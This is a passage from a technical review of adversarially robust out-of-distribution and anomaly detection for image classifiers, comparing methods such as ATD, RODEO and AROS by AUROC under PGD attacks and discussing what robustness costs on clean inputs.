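The same paper retested older detectors under harsher conditions than most had been tested under before. The attack, PGD with an L∞ budget of 8/255, followed the gradient of the detection score itself. It could lower the scores of in-distribution images, raise those of OOD images, or do both. The researchers retrained the main defences at this budget and averaged AUROC over eight OOD datasets, including handwritten digits, scenes, birds, flowers and single household objects.

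Each classifier was tested with four detection scores: maximum softmax, OpenMax (which recalibrates the logits) and two that measure how far an image's features lie from those of the known classes. For each dataset, the table uses the score that did best under the two-sided attack. ATOM, OpenGAN and ATD have their own scores.

| Method | Attacked in training | CIFAR-10, in-distribution attacked | CIFAR-10, OOD attacked | CIFAR-10, both attacked | CIFAR-100, both attacked |
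|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenGAN on features | Nothing | 47.3% | 42.5% | 26.6% | 8.8% |
| Adversarial training | Labelled images | 42.9% | 52.7% | 23.2% | 13.6% |
| HAT | Labelled images | 61.3% | 64.8% | 41.5% | 36.3% |
| AOE | Labelled images | 52.8% | 58.6% | 29.8% | 25.5% |
| ALOE | Labelled images and outliers | 66.4% | 53.8% | 28.7% | 26.4% |
| ATOM | Half of the outliers | 15.6% | 44.7% | 6.7% | 8.5% |
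| ATD | In-distribution images and real outliers | 83.7% | 86.2% | 69.3% | 55.3% |

Every earlier method scored below 50% under the two-sided attack. The paper's best detector on clean images, a large vision transformer, fell from 99.5% to 0.0%. ATD stayed above chance on both datasets, even though it was attacked with 100 steps of PGD and most of the others with 10. Its AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 94.3% on clean images, 69.3% under PGD, and only slightly lower, 68.8%, under AutoAttack, a sequence of four attacks.

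ALOE's result is the most surprising. At a budget of 1/255, attacking the outliers had raised its AUROC on CIFAR-10 to 13 points above AOE's, but here the two did about equally well. At 4/255, AOE scored 55.9% and ALOE only 42.2%. Even HAT, which uses no outliers, beat both. One possible reason is the conflict in the two-pixel example, where larger budgets close the gap that joint training needs between labelled images and outliers. But these are retrained versions, and ALOE may have needed different settings at the larger budget.

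An attack's target matters as much as its size. OSAD, an earlier defence that trains on attacked labelled images and learns to reconstruct the clean ones, had passed tests in which attackers tried to change the predicted class. When Azizmalayeri and colleagues repeated such an attack on in-distribution images, OSAD's AUROC was 81.3%, but it was 54.4% when the attack targeted the detection score instead. This strengthens the earlier doubt about SaGD's high scores.

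### How a robust detector can score below chance

ATOM did well in its developers' tests, which covered only attacks on OOD inputs, but it has the lowest scores in the table under the two-sided attack. The harm from leaving the labelled images unattacked in training is clearest on CIFAR-100, where ATOM's AUROC was 92.5% without an attack, 72.8% when the attack altered OOD images, and 8.9% when it altered in-distribution images.

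A detector can withstand attacks on OOD images and still fail when in-distribution images are attacked. Suppose it gives in-distribution images a score of 0.9 and OOD images a score of 0.1. Training on attacked outliers has flattened the score around the OOD images, so an attack raises their score only to 0.3. Every in-distribution image still ranks higher, and the AUROC is 100%. The score is still steep around the in-distribution images, so an attack on them lowers their score from 0.9 to 0.05. They then all rank below the clean OOD images, and the AUROC is 0%.

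An attack can push a detector's score below 50% by reversing how it ranks images. This is possible when the detector responds strongly to the image. A detector that ignored the image and returned a random number would score 50% under any attack.

Azizmalayeri and colleagues don't test ACET or RATIO. They cite ACET as a method that leaves in-distribution images unattacked, so it probably shares ATOM's weakness.

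Azizmalayeri and colleagues reported an AUROC of 44.7% for ATOM on CIFAR-10 when only OOD images were attacked. Chen and colleagues had reported 83.78% at the same budget with 100 steps and five restarts. The test datasets overlap only partly, which may account for some of the difference, but 39 points is a lot, and Azizmalayeri and colleagues don't explain it.

The two-sided test is also harsher than most real situations. The attacker can change both images in each pair by the full amount allowed, so a detector can resist either attack alone and still fail when they are combined. ATD scores 83.7% and 86.2% under the one-sided attacks, but 69.3% under the combined attack. In their appendix, Azizmalayeri and colleagues acknowledge that attacking one side at a time is more reasonable in practice. Under one-sided attacks, several older methods scored slightly above chance on CIFAR-10, though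 ATD still led by at least 17 points.

### How much the feature extractor supplies

ATD begins training with an extractor that is already robust, which none of the older methods in the table have in addition to their own training. Azizmalayeri and colleagues removed or replaced the main parts one at a time on CIFAR-10:

| Feature extractor | Discriminator trained on | In-distribution attacked | OOD attacked | Both attacked |
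|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | Attacked images | 26.3% | 14.7% | 2.9% |
| HAT | Clean images | 74.1% | 72.0% | 51.1% |
| None | Attacked images | 78.9% | 77.1% | 56.0% |
| HAT | Attacked images | 83.7% | 86.2% | 69.3% |

Under the two-sided attack, removing the extractor lowers AUROC by 13 points, and removing the discriminator's adversarial training lowers it by 18. The 13 points are only what the extractor adds when the discriminator is already adversarially trained. With HAT features and no attacks on the discriminator, AUROC is 51.1%, while OpenGAN on pixels, which has neither defence, scored 0.0%. Either defence alone therefore provides most of the 69 points, and adding the other provides a smaller gain.

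Using an ordinary feature extractor is worse than using none. The discriminator receives only the extracted features, so if an attack can give a photograph of a house the features of a truck, no amount of training will enable the discriminator to distinguish the two.

The contributions to performance look different in the results for individual OOD datasets. The next table compares ATD with the combination of HAT and OpenMax, which is the best detector based on the pretrained classifier alone. CIFAR-10 is the in-distribution dataset, and both in-distribution and OOD images are attacked.

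| OOD inputs | HAT with OpenMax | ATD |
|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 44.1% | 93.7% |
| MNIST | 45.2% | 90.2% |
| Birds | 32.0% | 69.0% |
| Places365 | 43.8% | 60.7% |
| TinyImageNet | 40.6% | 47.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 36.8% | 38.0% |

ATD roughly doubles the score on flowers and digits. On CIFAR-100 images, which resemble CIFAR-10 the most and so are the hardest to tell from the training data, ATD is little more robust than its extractor and does no better than guessing. The average of 69.3% excludes CIFAR-100.

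### Detection without labels

HAT needs labelled classes to train on, but in one-class novelty detection the training data are unlabelled examples of a single normal kind, such as undamaged bottles from a production line, with no anomalies. A softmax over one class always returns 1, so its confidence can't distinguish normal images from anomalies. Experimenters often simulate the problem by treating one CIFAR-10 class as normal and the other nine as anomalies, then averaging the results over all ten choices of normal class.

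Early methods used autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then rebuild it. An autoencoder trained only on normal images should rebuild other images badly, so its error serves as the novelty score. However, *ARAE* (2020) points out that an autoencoder trained only on the digit 8 can also rebuild a 1 perfectly. ARAE trains the autoencoder on attacked images to discourage it from relying on the low-level features that make this possible. Its main purpose was to improve detection, and Lo and colleagues note that ARAE's robustness test attacked only normal images.

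PrincipaLS also attacks the normal images during training, but it restricts the compressed version of each image to a few patterns learned from normal data, which leaves an attack fewer ways to alter the result. When both normal and outlier images were attacked at 8/255, AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 3.4% for an ordinary autoencoder, 14.5% with adversarial training and 24.6% with PrincipaLS. Even without an attack, PrincipaLS scored only 57.7%, where chance is 50%.

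Mirzaei, Nafez and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Negative Pairs for Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection*, supply the missing anomalies by distorting normal images. Their method, COBRA, trains on attacked versions of both the normal and the distorted images. Its loss pulls different views of the same image together in feature space and pushes each image away from its own distorted copy. At test time, COBRA treats an image as suspect if its features don't resemble those of any normal training image. Under a PGD attack with a budget of 4/255 on both sides, 1,000 steps and ten starting points, its AUROC on CIFAR-10 fell from 83.7% to 62.3%. Training with only a loss for telling normal from distorted images, as in the plain discriminator approach, gave an AUROC of 49.6% under attack.

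Some of COBRA's other figures look wrong. Under attack, its AUROC rose from 92.8% to 96.4% on MNIST and from 60.7% to 84.9% on photographs of carpets. An attacker can always leave an image unchanged, so a working attack can't raise the detector's AUROC. Either the PGD attack failed in these cases or the numbers contain errors.

A robust feature extractor can do nearly as well on CIFAR-10 with no further training. In *Killing it with Zero-Shot*, Mirzaei, Jafari and colleagues (2025) used a network adversarially pretrained on ImageNet to score each test image by the distance from its features to the nearest features of normal images. This method, ZARND, had an AUROC of 62.4% on CIFAR-10 when both normal and anomalous test images were attacked with 100 steps of PGD at 4/255. The same procedure with an ordinary pretrained network scored 0.0%. Under the longer attack in the COBRA tests, ZARND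 scored 56.0%.

ImageNet contains many animals and vehicles like those in CIFAR-10, so the pretrained network had already learned to tell them apart. It was much less useful on house numbers, where the task is to separate one digit from the other nine. Mirzaei and colleagues measured an AUROC for ZARND of 53.5% on clean house-number images and 9.6% under attack. COBRA, which learned its features from the house numbers themselves, scored 58.2% under attack.

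## Do generated outliers have to resemble the training data?

Detectors such as COBRA and ATD generate outliers, but designers must decide what these should look like. *RODEO* recommends keeping them close to the training data, but its experiments support only the weaker claim that outliers should be the same kind of image as the training data, such as brain scans for a brain-scan detector. In those experiments, making the outliers even more similar didn't always help.

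### Swapping the outliers in ALOE and ATD

*RODEO* starts its argument with an experiment on two existing detectors, ALOE and ATD. The researchers first trained both on CIFAR-10 with TinyImageNet photographs as the outliers. They then replaced the photographs with house numbers (SVHN), handwritten digits (MNIST) or Gaussian noise, changed nothing else, and tested against CIFAR-100. *RODEO* reports that both detectors got notably worse, especially under attack, and attributes this to the new outliers being further from CIFAR-10.

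Both detectors probably had little robustness to begin with. In the paper's detailed results for the same two datasets, a two-sided attack lowered ALOE's AUROC from 78.8% to 16.1% and ATD's from 82.0% to 37.1%.

The outliers also differed in variety, not only in distance, since digits and noise are much less varied than photographs. TinyImageNet resembles both the CIFAR-10 training images and the CIFAR-100 test images, so the experiment can't show which resemblance matters.

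The paper supports its explanation with a theorem about Gaussian data. In the one-dimensional case, suppose in-distribution values centre on 0 and OOD test values on 4, both with a standard deviation of 1. The detector puts its threshold halfway between 0 and the centre of the training outliers, and an attacker can move any value by 0.5.

| Centre of training outliers | Threshold | In-distribution inputs rejected | OOD inputs accepted | Average error |
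|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 30.9% | 0.6% | 15.7% |
| 4 | 2 | 6.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| 6 | 3 | 0.6% | 30.9% | 15.7% |

The theorem covers only training outliers that are at least as far away as the OOD test inputs, and it proves that moving the outliers further away raises the error. The top row shows that outliers can also be too close, in which case the detector rejects too many in-distribution inputs.

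The theorem doesn't explain the experiment, though. Moving the training outliers along a line shifts the threshold but doesn't change the ranking of the inputs, so the AUROC would be the same in all three rows.

A second theorem, about the variety of the outliers, fits better. If all the training outliers lie on one side of the data, the detector accepts OOD inputs on the opposite side, and its average error reaches 50%. If the outliers surround the data, the detector learns a closed boundary that can catch OOD inputs from any direction.

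### How RODEO makes an outlier

RODEO changes real training images into pictures of something else. It uses a diffusion model, a generator that turns noise into an image over many small steps, and CLIP, which measures how well an image matches a phrase. For a detector whose normal class is screws, it works as follows:

1. Use Word2Vec, a model that places words with related meanings close together, to find the 1,000 nearest neighbours of "screw", such as "nail".
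2. Remove words that mean nearly the same as "screw". The cut-off is the average distance between CLIP's representations of two ImageNet class names.
3. Add descriptions of damage from a fixed list of 14, such as "a photo of a broken screw".
4. Choose one of these phrases and a real photograph of a screw. Add as much noise to the photograph as the diffusion model would have left between steps 300 and 600 of its 1,000. (The paper's appendix gives a range of 0 to 600.)
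5. Remove the noise step by step, steering the image towards the phrase.
6. Discard the result if it still matches the word "screw" too well.

Step 5 draws each less noisy image from

$$x_{t-1}\sim\mathcal N\big(\mu(x_t\mid c)+s\,\Sigma(x_t\mid c)\,\nabla_{x_t}\,\mathrm{sim}(x_t,c),\;\Sigma(x_t\mid c)\big)$$

where c is the phrase, μ and Σ are the diffusion model's own prediction and its uncertainty, sim is CLIP's similarity score, and s sets the strength of the steering. Because the process starts from a partly noisy photograph, the result keeps some of the original's layout and style. More noise at the start allows a bigger change.

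The cut-off in step 6 is the average similarity between ImageNet photographs and the names of classes they don't belong to. An outlier is kept only if its similarity to "screw" is no higher than this cut-off. This should remove most images that are still in-distribution, but it may also remove useful outliers. For example, CLIP may give an image of a broken screw a high score because it still shows a screw.

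RODEO generates as many outliers as there are training images in one class, or up to 3,000 if a class is very small. It then trains a classifier with an extra class for the outliers, as ATOM does, but attacks every image, in-distribution or not, with ten steps of PGD. If there is only one normal class, the classifier distinguishes normal images from outliers. The output for the extra class is the OOD score.

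### When near outliers help

The most informative test changes the source of the outliers but keeps RODEO's detector and training procedure. Each cell in the table shows the AUROC for one-class novelty detection, first on clean images and then under a 1,000-step PGD attack on both normal and anomalous images. The attack budget is 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and MNIST and 2/255 for the other datasets. MVTec-AD contains photographs of industrial products with and without defects.

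| Outliers | CIFAR-10 | MNIST | Head CT scans | COVID-19 chest images | MVTec-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 64.4% → 15.2% | 60.1% → 11.6% | 59.0% → 0.5% | 40.7% → 0.0% | 41.9% → 0.0% |
| ImageNet photographs | 87.3% → 69.3% | 90.0% → 42.8% | 61.8% → 1.3% | 62.7% → 23.4% | 64.6% → 0.0% |
| ImageNet blended with normal images | 59.4% → 30.8% | 59.6% → 1.7% | 54.4% → 20.6% | 69.2% → 50.2% | 58.5% → 0.5% |
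| FITYMI | 29.5% → 15.5% | 76.0% → 51.1% | 63.7% → 6.9% | 42.7% → 12.4% | 43.5% → 7.2% |
| Dream-OOD | 58.2% → 24.7% | 80.5% → 51.4% | 69.9% → 1.2% | 44.1% → 0.1% | 55.0% → 12.7% |
| RODEO | 87.4% → 70.2% | 99.4% → 94.6% | 87.3% → 68.6% | 79.6% → 58.3% | 61.5% → 14.9% |

On CIFAR-10, ordinary ImageNet photographs did almost as well as RODEO's generated images. On CIFAR-100, which the table omits, the photographs did slightly better under attack, with an AUROC of 64.5% compared with 61.3%. RODEO does better when ImageNet contains nothing like the training data. On head scans, it raised the AUROC under attack from 1.3% to 68.6%.

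Resembling the training data isn't enough to make generated outliers useful. FITYMI generates outliers with a diffusion model that is trained on the normal images but stopped early, so its pictures look like flawed copies of them. On CIFAR-10, the detector trained with these outliers scored below chance even without an attack. A detector that learns to reject flawed pictures of dogs may also reject real dogs, yet accept cats, which share fewer features with the flawed pictures.

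Blending ImageNet photographs with normal images caused a similar problem. On CIFAR-10, the blended images scored 3.34 on the paper's combined measure of closeness and variety, above the 3.21 for plain ImageNet photographs. But under attack, the detector trained on blends had less than half the AUROC of the one trained on plain photographs. A blend still shows part of the normal object, so training penalises the detector for recognising that object.

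Near outliers also can't replace attacks during training. A detector trained on RODEO's outliers without any attacked images had an AUROC on CIFAR-10 of 93.1% on clean images and 0.0% under PGD.

RODEO's attacked AUROC for novelty detection averaged 63.5% over 11 datasets, twice that of the next best method, PrincipaLS (31.7%). It did poorly on house numbers (33.8%) and on MVTec-AD, where it scored 14.9% and PrincipaLS scored 24.0%. Defects in MVTec-AD can be small, and a generator that works from phrases like "with a scratch" may not reproduce the ones that matter.

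### RODEO on the CIFAR datasets

For OOD detection with several labelled classes, the published averages understate RODEO's advantage over ATD. With CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data, the averages under attack are 69.5% for RODEO and about 69% for ATD, but only RODEO's average includes CIFAR-100, the hardest OOD test. Over the same nine OOD datasets, RODEO averages 69.5% and ATD 64.9%. With CIFAR-100 as the in-distribution data, RODEO averages 64.7% and ATD 49.0%.

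| In-distribution data | OOD inputs, attacked | ATD | RODEO |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 37.1% | 37.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | 46.1% | 46.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 68.1% | 85.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 12.1% | 29.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 47.7% | 83.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | Places365 | 40.0% | 66.6% |

The largest gains from near outliers were on photographs of scenes. This is evidence against the idea that near outliers work by training the detector to make fine distinctions, since they should then help most when the OOD images closely resemble the training data. On the pair of datasets from the swap experiment, RODEO improved on ATD by less than a point, and both remained below chance.

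### What the generator already knows

RODEO doesn't need a collection of outliers, but it relies on a generator and a CLIP model already trained on a large image collection. Both come from GLIDE, an image-generation system, and the paper gives their training data as 67 million samples, close to the size of Tiny Images. With RODEO, though, the user doesn't have to search, clean or even have those images.

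The generator learned what a nail or a crack looks like from this earlier training. None of the paper's experiments use the same method with a generator trained on less data, so they don't measure how much robustness depends on that training. They do show that more data isn't sufficient. Dream-OOD uses Stable Diffusion, which was trained on about five billion samples, and it did worse than RODEO on all nine datasets tested.

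The starting photograph also seems to matter. When Stable Diffusion generated outliers from text prompts alone, the attacked AUROC on head scans was only 2.2%. A generator trained on few head scans can't easily produce one from a description, but it can alter an existing one.

### AROS generates features instead of images

Unlike ATD, AROS uses no outlier images and never attacks an outlier. *Adversarially Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Lyapunov-Stabilized Embeddings* builds the detector in four steps:

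1. Adversarially train a classifier on the in-distribution images, then remove its last layer so that it outputs an embedding.
2. Fit a Gaussian distribution to the embeddings of each class. Draw random points from it and keep those with a probability density below a small threshold, such as 0.001. These points serve as the outliers.
3. Pass the real and generated embeddings through a layer that moves each one gradually towards a resting point.
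4. Classify the result as in-distribution or outlier. The last layer's weight vectors are at right angles to each other, which helps to keep the two groups apart.

The layer in step 3 is a neural ordinary differential equation. The embedding is its starting state z(0), which then changes according to

$$\frac{dz}{dt}=h(z)$$

where h is a small trained network and t runs from 0 to 5. A point z* with h(z*) = 0 is an equilibrium, because a state that starts there doesn't move. The equilibrium is stable if every state that starts close enough to it stays close, and asymptotically stable if those states also return to it. A ball at the bottom of a bowl is in a stable equilibrium, and a ball balanced on top of a hill is not.

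AROS tries to make the equilibria of both groups stable, so that the effect of a small attack on the embedding fades. Whether it fades depends on the matrix A of partial derivatives of h at the equilibrium. If every eigenvalue of A has a negative real part, small displacements die out. Training uses a simpler condition that guarantees this: each entry on the diagonal of A must be negative and larger in size than all the other entries in its row combined. For example,

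$$A=\begin{pmatrix}-3&1\\1&-2\end{pmatrix}$$

meets the condition, and its eigenvalues are about −3.62 and −1.38. By t = 5, a small displacement has shrunk to at most e^(−1.38 × 5), or about a thousandth of its original size.

The loss combines ordinary classification of real and generated embeddings with three penalties. One discourages embeddings that start far from an equilibrium, and the other two discourage violations of the condition on A.

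This doesn't guarantee robustness. Stability applies only to states that start close enough to an equilibrium, and the theory doesn't specify how close that is for a trained network. An attack could move an embedding far enough that it settles at the other group's equilibrium. The penalties also apply only to the training embeddings.

### The stability term does most of the work

The reported robustness is much higher than RODEO's, especially when the OOD images resemble the training data. The attack used 1,000 steps of PGD on both sides, with a budget of 8/255 for CIFAR and 4/255 for ImageNet.

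| In-distribution data | OOD inputs | RODEO, clean → attacked | AROS, clean → attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 75.6% → 37.8% | 88.2% → 80.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 61.5% → 29.0% | 74.3% → 67.0% |
| ImageNet | Textures | 71.3% → 19.4% | 78.3% → 69.2% |
| Mean of 15 pairs | | 82.1% → 44.4% | 82.0% → 74.0% |

AROS doesn't score highest on every test set. For a CIFAR-100 detector tested on attacked LSUN scenes, the AROS paper reports 63.1% for RODEO, but the RODEO paper reports 83.1%, well above AROS's 68.1%. The iSUN figures differ in the same way. The clean scores in the two papers are identical, so the differences look like copying errors. Correcting them would raise RODEO's mean by about two points.

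The researchers also changed one part of AROS at a time. The table gives the AUROC under attack.

| Version | CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10 | ImageNet vs Textures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full AROS | 80.1% | 67.0% | 69.2% |
| Random noise as the generated embeddings | 76.5% | 61.3% | 67.4% |
| Ordinary last layer | 67.3% | 57.1% | 60.7% |
| Classifier trained without attacks | 56.7% | 41.8% | 36.0% |
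| No stability penalties | 17.6% | 12.7% | 18.8% |

Removing the stability penalties worsened results by 50 to 63 points. Replacing the sampled embeddings with random noise worsened results by 2 to 6 points here, and by about 8 when the OOD images were house numbers. So the outliers hardly have to resemble the training data if the embedding is stable.

Stability is useful even when a detector trains without outliers. SODEF, the stable classifier whose loss AROS adapts, reached 65.3% on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 when combined with the OpenMax score. AROS with an ordinary last layer trained on generated outliers and scored only two points higher.

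The sampling contributes little, perhaps partly because the density threshold doesn't reliably select unusual points. Probability density depends on the scale and number of the features. For a Gaussian with a variance of 1 in each of ten dimensions, the density is only about 0.0001 even at the centre, so every point falls below a threshold of 0.001. A network's embeddings have far more dimensions and different variances, so the same threshold could keep nearly all the points or hardly any. The paper reports that AROS performs consistently across different thresholds, as one would expect if the choice of points matters little.

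### Lowering the energy of synthetic outliers

Botschen, Kirchheim and Ortmeier, in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adversarial Outlier Exposure*, presented a much cheaper way to attack generated images at a 2025 workshop. Their detector scores an image by its energy, which it calculates from the logits f₁ to f_K:

$$E(x)=-\log\sum_{k=1}^{K}e^{f_k(x)}$$

Large logits give low energy, which the detector treats as a sign that the image is familiar. Logits of 5, 1 and 0 give an energy of −5.02, and three logits of 0 give −1.10. Energy can be low even when confidence is also low. Three logits of 5 give a confidence of only 33%, but their energy is −6.10, the lowest of these examples.

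The outliers are about 10,000 images from a GAN that trained only on the in-distribution data. Sampling from it with twice the usual variance makes the images less realistic. Each outlier then takes a single step that lowers its energy:

$$\hat x = x-\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x E(x))$$

with ε = 0.5. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is half the full brightness range, but the altered images still don't resemble the training classes. The network, which has already learned to classify the training images, then trains for ten more epochs with the usual outlier exposure loss on the altered outliers.

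The attack lowers an outlier's energy, while the loss rewards equal class probabilities. Raising every logit by the same amount lowers the energy without changing these probabilities, so training doesn't directly force the energy of an attacked outlier back up.

Clean detection improved all the same. The table gives averages over eight OOD datasets, two of which are noise.

| Training | CIFAR-10 AUROC | CIFAR-10 FPR at 95% TPR | CIFAR-100 AUROC | CIFAR-100 FPR at 95% TPR |
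|---|---|---|---|---|
| No outliers | 86.9% | 43.7% | 81.8% | 47.5% |
| Generated outliers | 93.8% | 28.9% | 84.4% | 42.4% |
| Generated outliers with random noise | 96.6% | 16.3% | 91.1% | 31.2% |
| Generated outliers, attacked | 96.8% | 16.0% | 93.7% | 24.7% |

Random noise gave nearly all the improvement on CIFAR-10 and most of it on CIFAR-100. The attack itself added 0.2 points of AUROC on CIFAR-10 and 2.6 on CIFAR-100. Botschen and colleagues also found that training with PGD worked less well than training with the single-step attack, and that also attacking the in-distribution images made performance significantly worse.

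In a robustness test using a one-step attack on only the OOD images, detectors trained on attacked outliers stayed clearly above chance at every attack budget up to 1. Detectors trained on unattacked outliers fell below chance on some datasets once the budget exceeded 0.75.

This is a weak test. Ten steps of PGD had already defeated ordinary outlier exposure at a budget of 1/255, or about 0.004. The one-step attack is also designed to make the class probabilities unequal, while the detector uses energy. The results show some resistance to crude changes, but not how well the detector would withstand PGD aimed at its energy score.

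### Collected images, generated images and generated features

The methods differ in what they require and in how they fail.

| Source of outliers | Data needed | Reported computation | Main ways to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collected images (ALOE, ATOM) | A large pool without the training classes | About 21 hours to train ATOM on one GPU | Hidden members of the training classes; the wrong kind of image |
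| Generated images (RODEO) | Class names and a pretrained generator | One hour for about 10,000 small or 1,000 large images, then about 16 hours of training for OOD detection | Images that still show the class; defects the generator can't draw |
| Generated images (Botschen and colleagues) | In-distribution images, which also train the GAN | Ten epochs of further training, with one attack step per outlier | Unrealistic images; untested against strong attacks |
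| Generated features (AROS) | Labelled in-distribution images | 200 epochs of adversarial training, then 100 for the detector | Features that match no real image; an extractor that attacks can fool |

The hours come from different hardware and networks, so they give only a rough idea of the compute needed. With small images, RODEO spends more time on training than on generating outliers. CIFAR-10 needs about 5,000 outliers, which take half an hour to generate at the reported rate, and adversarial training takes most of the remaining time. Large medical images take ten times as long to generate.

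Collected photographs are a reasonable choice when the training data are also everyday photographs, as the CIFAR-10 results with ImageNet show. For scans or other specialised images, randomly collected photographs can leave the detector with almost no robustness, and altering real training images works much better. Generating features removes the need for outlier images but requires a robust extractor. Without adversarial training of the extractor, AROS lost 23 to 33 points in the comparisons above.

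The sources can also be combined. Adding photographs of food to AROS's generated embeddings raised its AUROC under attack by 1.1 to 1.5 points on the six pairs of datasets tested.

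## What does robustness cost on inputs that nobody attacks?

Most of the images that reach a deployed detector come from people who aren't trying to fool it. Among these images, a defence against attacks may cause the classifier to mislabel more of the familiar ones and the detector to miss more of the unfamiliar ones. The defence can also make training take longer. A network can label images as well as before and still become a poor detector, because accuracy depends only on which class has the highest probability, while a confidence-based detector depends on how high that probability is.

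The table compares each method with a baseline on unattacked images. The baseline is ordinary training for accuracy, and training on the same outliers without attacking any images for AUROC. The rows use different networks and different OOD images, so only the two numbers within a cell are comparable.

| Method and training data | Attacked in training | L∞ budget | Accuracy, baseline → method | Clean AUROC, baseline → method |
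|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACET with noise, CIFAR-10 | Outliers | 0.3 | 91.13% → 91.56% | 85.0% → 85.2% |
| ACET with photographs, CIFAR-10 | Outliers | 0.01 | 90.1% → 89.3% | 92.4% → 90.7% |
| ALOE, CIFAR-10 | Labelled images and outliers | 1/255 | 94.08% → 93.89% | 98.54% → 98.34% |
| ALOE, CIFAR-100 | Labelled images and outliers | 1/255 | 75.26% → 71.62% | 87.73% → 83.72% |
| RODEO, one CIFAR-10 class as normal | Normal images and outliers | 8/255 | No classes to label | 93.1% → 87.4% |

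Chen and colleagues describe ALOE's accuracy as almost the same as that of ordinary training. That is fair for CIFAR-10, where the difference is 19 of the 10,000 test images. On CIFAR-100 it is 364 images, which is a real loss in exchange for robustness to changes of at most one brightness level per pixel value.

### Why attacked outliers cost little accuracy

ACET attacks only the outliers, so its classification term is the same as in ordinary training. If the outliers' neighbourhoods lie far from the labelled images, the network can satisfy both terms, as the two-pixel network with a hidden layer did.

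Noise images are about as far from the classes as an outlier can be, and training on attacked ones interfered little with classification in Hein and colleagues' experiments. Switching from ordinary training to ACET changed the test error from 8.87% to 8.44% on CIFAR-10, from 3.53% to 3.52% on SVHN and from 31.97% to 32.24% on CIFAR-100. The small improvement on CIFAR-10 could easily be due to chance. On MNIST the error rose from 0.51% to 0.66%, but the attack probably didn't cause the increase, because CEDA, which trains on noise without attacking it, had an error of 0.74%.

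The photograph version of ACET lost 0.8 points of accuracy. Part of that loss may come from shorter training, since Bitterwolf and colleagues trained it for 100 epochs and the ordinary network for 420. On SVHN, where the photographs look nothing like the house numbers, the same method reached 96.0% accuracy, compared with 95.5% for ordinary training.

The contrast between the two kinds of image is clearest in methods with guarantees. GOOD, a method by Bitterwolf and colleagues, limits confidence around outliers with a technique that others had used to guarantee correct labels around labelled images. On CIFAR-10, a classifier trained to guarantee labels at a budget of 2/255 reached 71.2% accuracy. The recommended version of GOOD used a slightly larger budget around the outliers and reached 90.1%, the same as ordinary training. On SVHN, the figures were 85.2% for guaranteed labels at a budget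 of 0.01 and 96.3% for GOOD at 0.03. The networks differed, but that is unlikely to explain gaps of 19 and 11 points.

### Why attacked labelled images cost more

The network only has to remain uncertain about an attacked outlier, but it has to keep assigning an attacked labelled image to the right class, and the attack may erase some of the fainter evidence for that class.

Suppose a classifier must separate two classes. One coarse cue, such as the overall shape, identifies the correct class in 85% of images, and no small change to an image can alter it. There are also 100 faint cues. Each is a pixel value that averages 0.01 above a reference value for one class and 0.01 below it for the other, with a standard deviation of 0.025. A single faint cue is correct only about 66% of the time. But if the cues vary independently, their average has a standard deviation of only 0.0025 and is correct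 more than 99.9% of the time. Ordinary training will therefore rely on the faint cues.

An attack with a budget of 1/255 can shift every faint cue by about 0.004 in the wrong direction. Their average is still right about 99% of the time, so adversarial training at this budget can keep using them. A budget of 8/255 allows a shift of about 0.031, which reverses the average in practically every image. Training at that budget has to fall back on the coarse cue, and accuracy on clean images drops to 85%. (The numbers are invented, and real images have cues of every strength in between.)

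This may also be why ALOE lost more accuracy on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10. CIFAR-100 has a hundred classes, several of them similar, so a classifier probably needs more of the faint evidence to tell them apart.

RATIO's smaller budget for labelled images limits this cost.

### Do more robust classifiers detect worse?

*One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) tested 21 detection methods on 56 ImageNet classifiers. All 56 were ResNet-50s, but their training differed, and some had trained adversarially at a range of attack budgets. None was optimised for OOD detection, so the study isolates how detection changes when training attacks only the labelled images.

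The table shows the networks trained with an L∞ budget and one trained the same way with a budget of zero. AUROC is measured without attacks and averaged over all 21 detectors and the study's OOD datasets.

| Training budget | Accuracy | Average clean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75.90% | 88.90% |
| 0.5/255 | 73.75% | 87.25% |
| 2/255 | 69.13% | 83.42% |
| 4/255 | 63.94% | 80.26% |
| 8/255 | 54.55% | 70.62% |

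Both columns fall at every step, so within this family the more robust classifiers do detect worse. The smallest budget costs less than two points of AUROC and the largest costs 18. Networks that trained with L2 budgets follow the same pattern. At an L2 budget of 0.5, accuracy was 73.22% and AUROC 87.50%, and at a budget of 3 they were 62.86% and 79.85%. (These L2 budgets don't carry over to RATIO. An ImageNet input has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR image, so the same L2 length changes each value only a seventh as much.)

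Other networks in the study suggest that lower classification accuracy doesn't fully explain the drop in detection. A network trained on restyled images had an accuracy of only 60.22%, lower than the network adversarially trained at 4/255, but its AUROC was 84.65%, more than four points higher. A network trained with CutMix, which pastes patches of one training image into another, classified better than the ordinary network, with an accuracy of 78.62%, but its AUROC of 79.65% was about as low as that of the network trained at 4/255.

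Across all 56 networks, Krumpl and colleagues found almost no overall correlation (0.04) between accuracy and detection. Detection improved with accuracy up to that of the original ResNet-50 (76.19%), then declined slightly. Most of the networks in the rising part were adversarially trained, so the rise may partly reflect the attack budgets used in their training.

Krumpl and colleagues note that adversarial training narrows the gaps between logits, which confidence-based detectors rely on. Accuracy and detection were strongly linked for the maximum-softmax detector, and much less so for one that measures distances between features. ALOE and RATIO both use confidence, the more vulnerable kind of score, but they also train on outliers, which none of the detectors in this study did.

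### How much outliers make up for

Chen and colleagues tested all the reduced versions of ALOE on unattacked images, and the results show how outliers affect performance on those images. For the last three rows of the table, they attacked the labelled images at 1/255 during training.

| Training | CIFAR-10 FPR at 95% TPR | CIFAR-10 AUROC | CIFAR-100 FPR at 95% TPR | CIFAR-100 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
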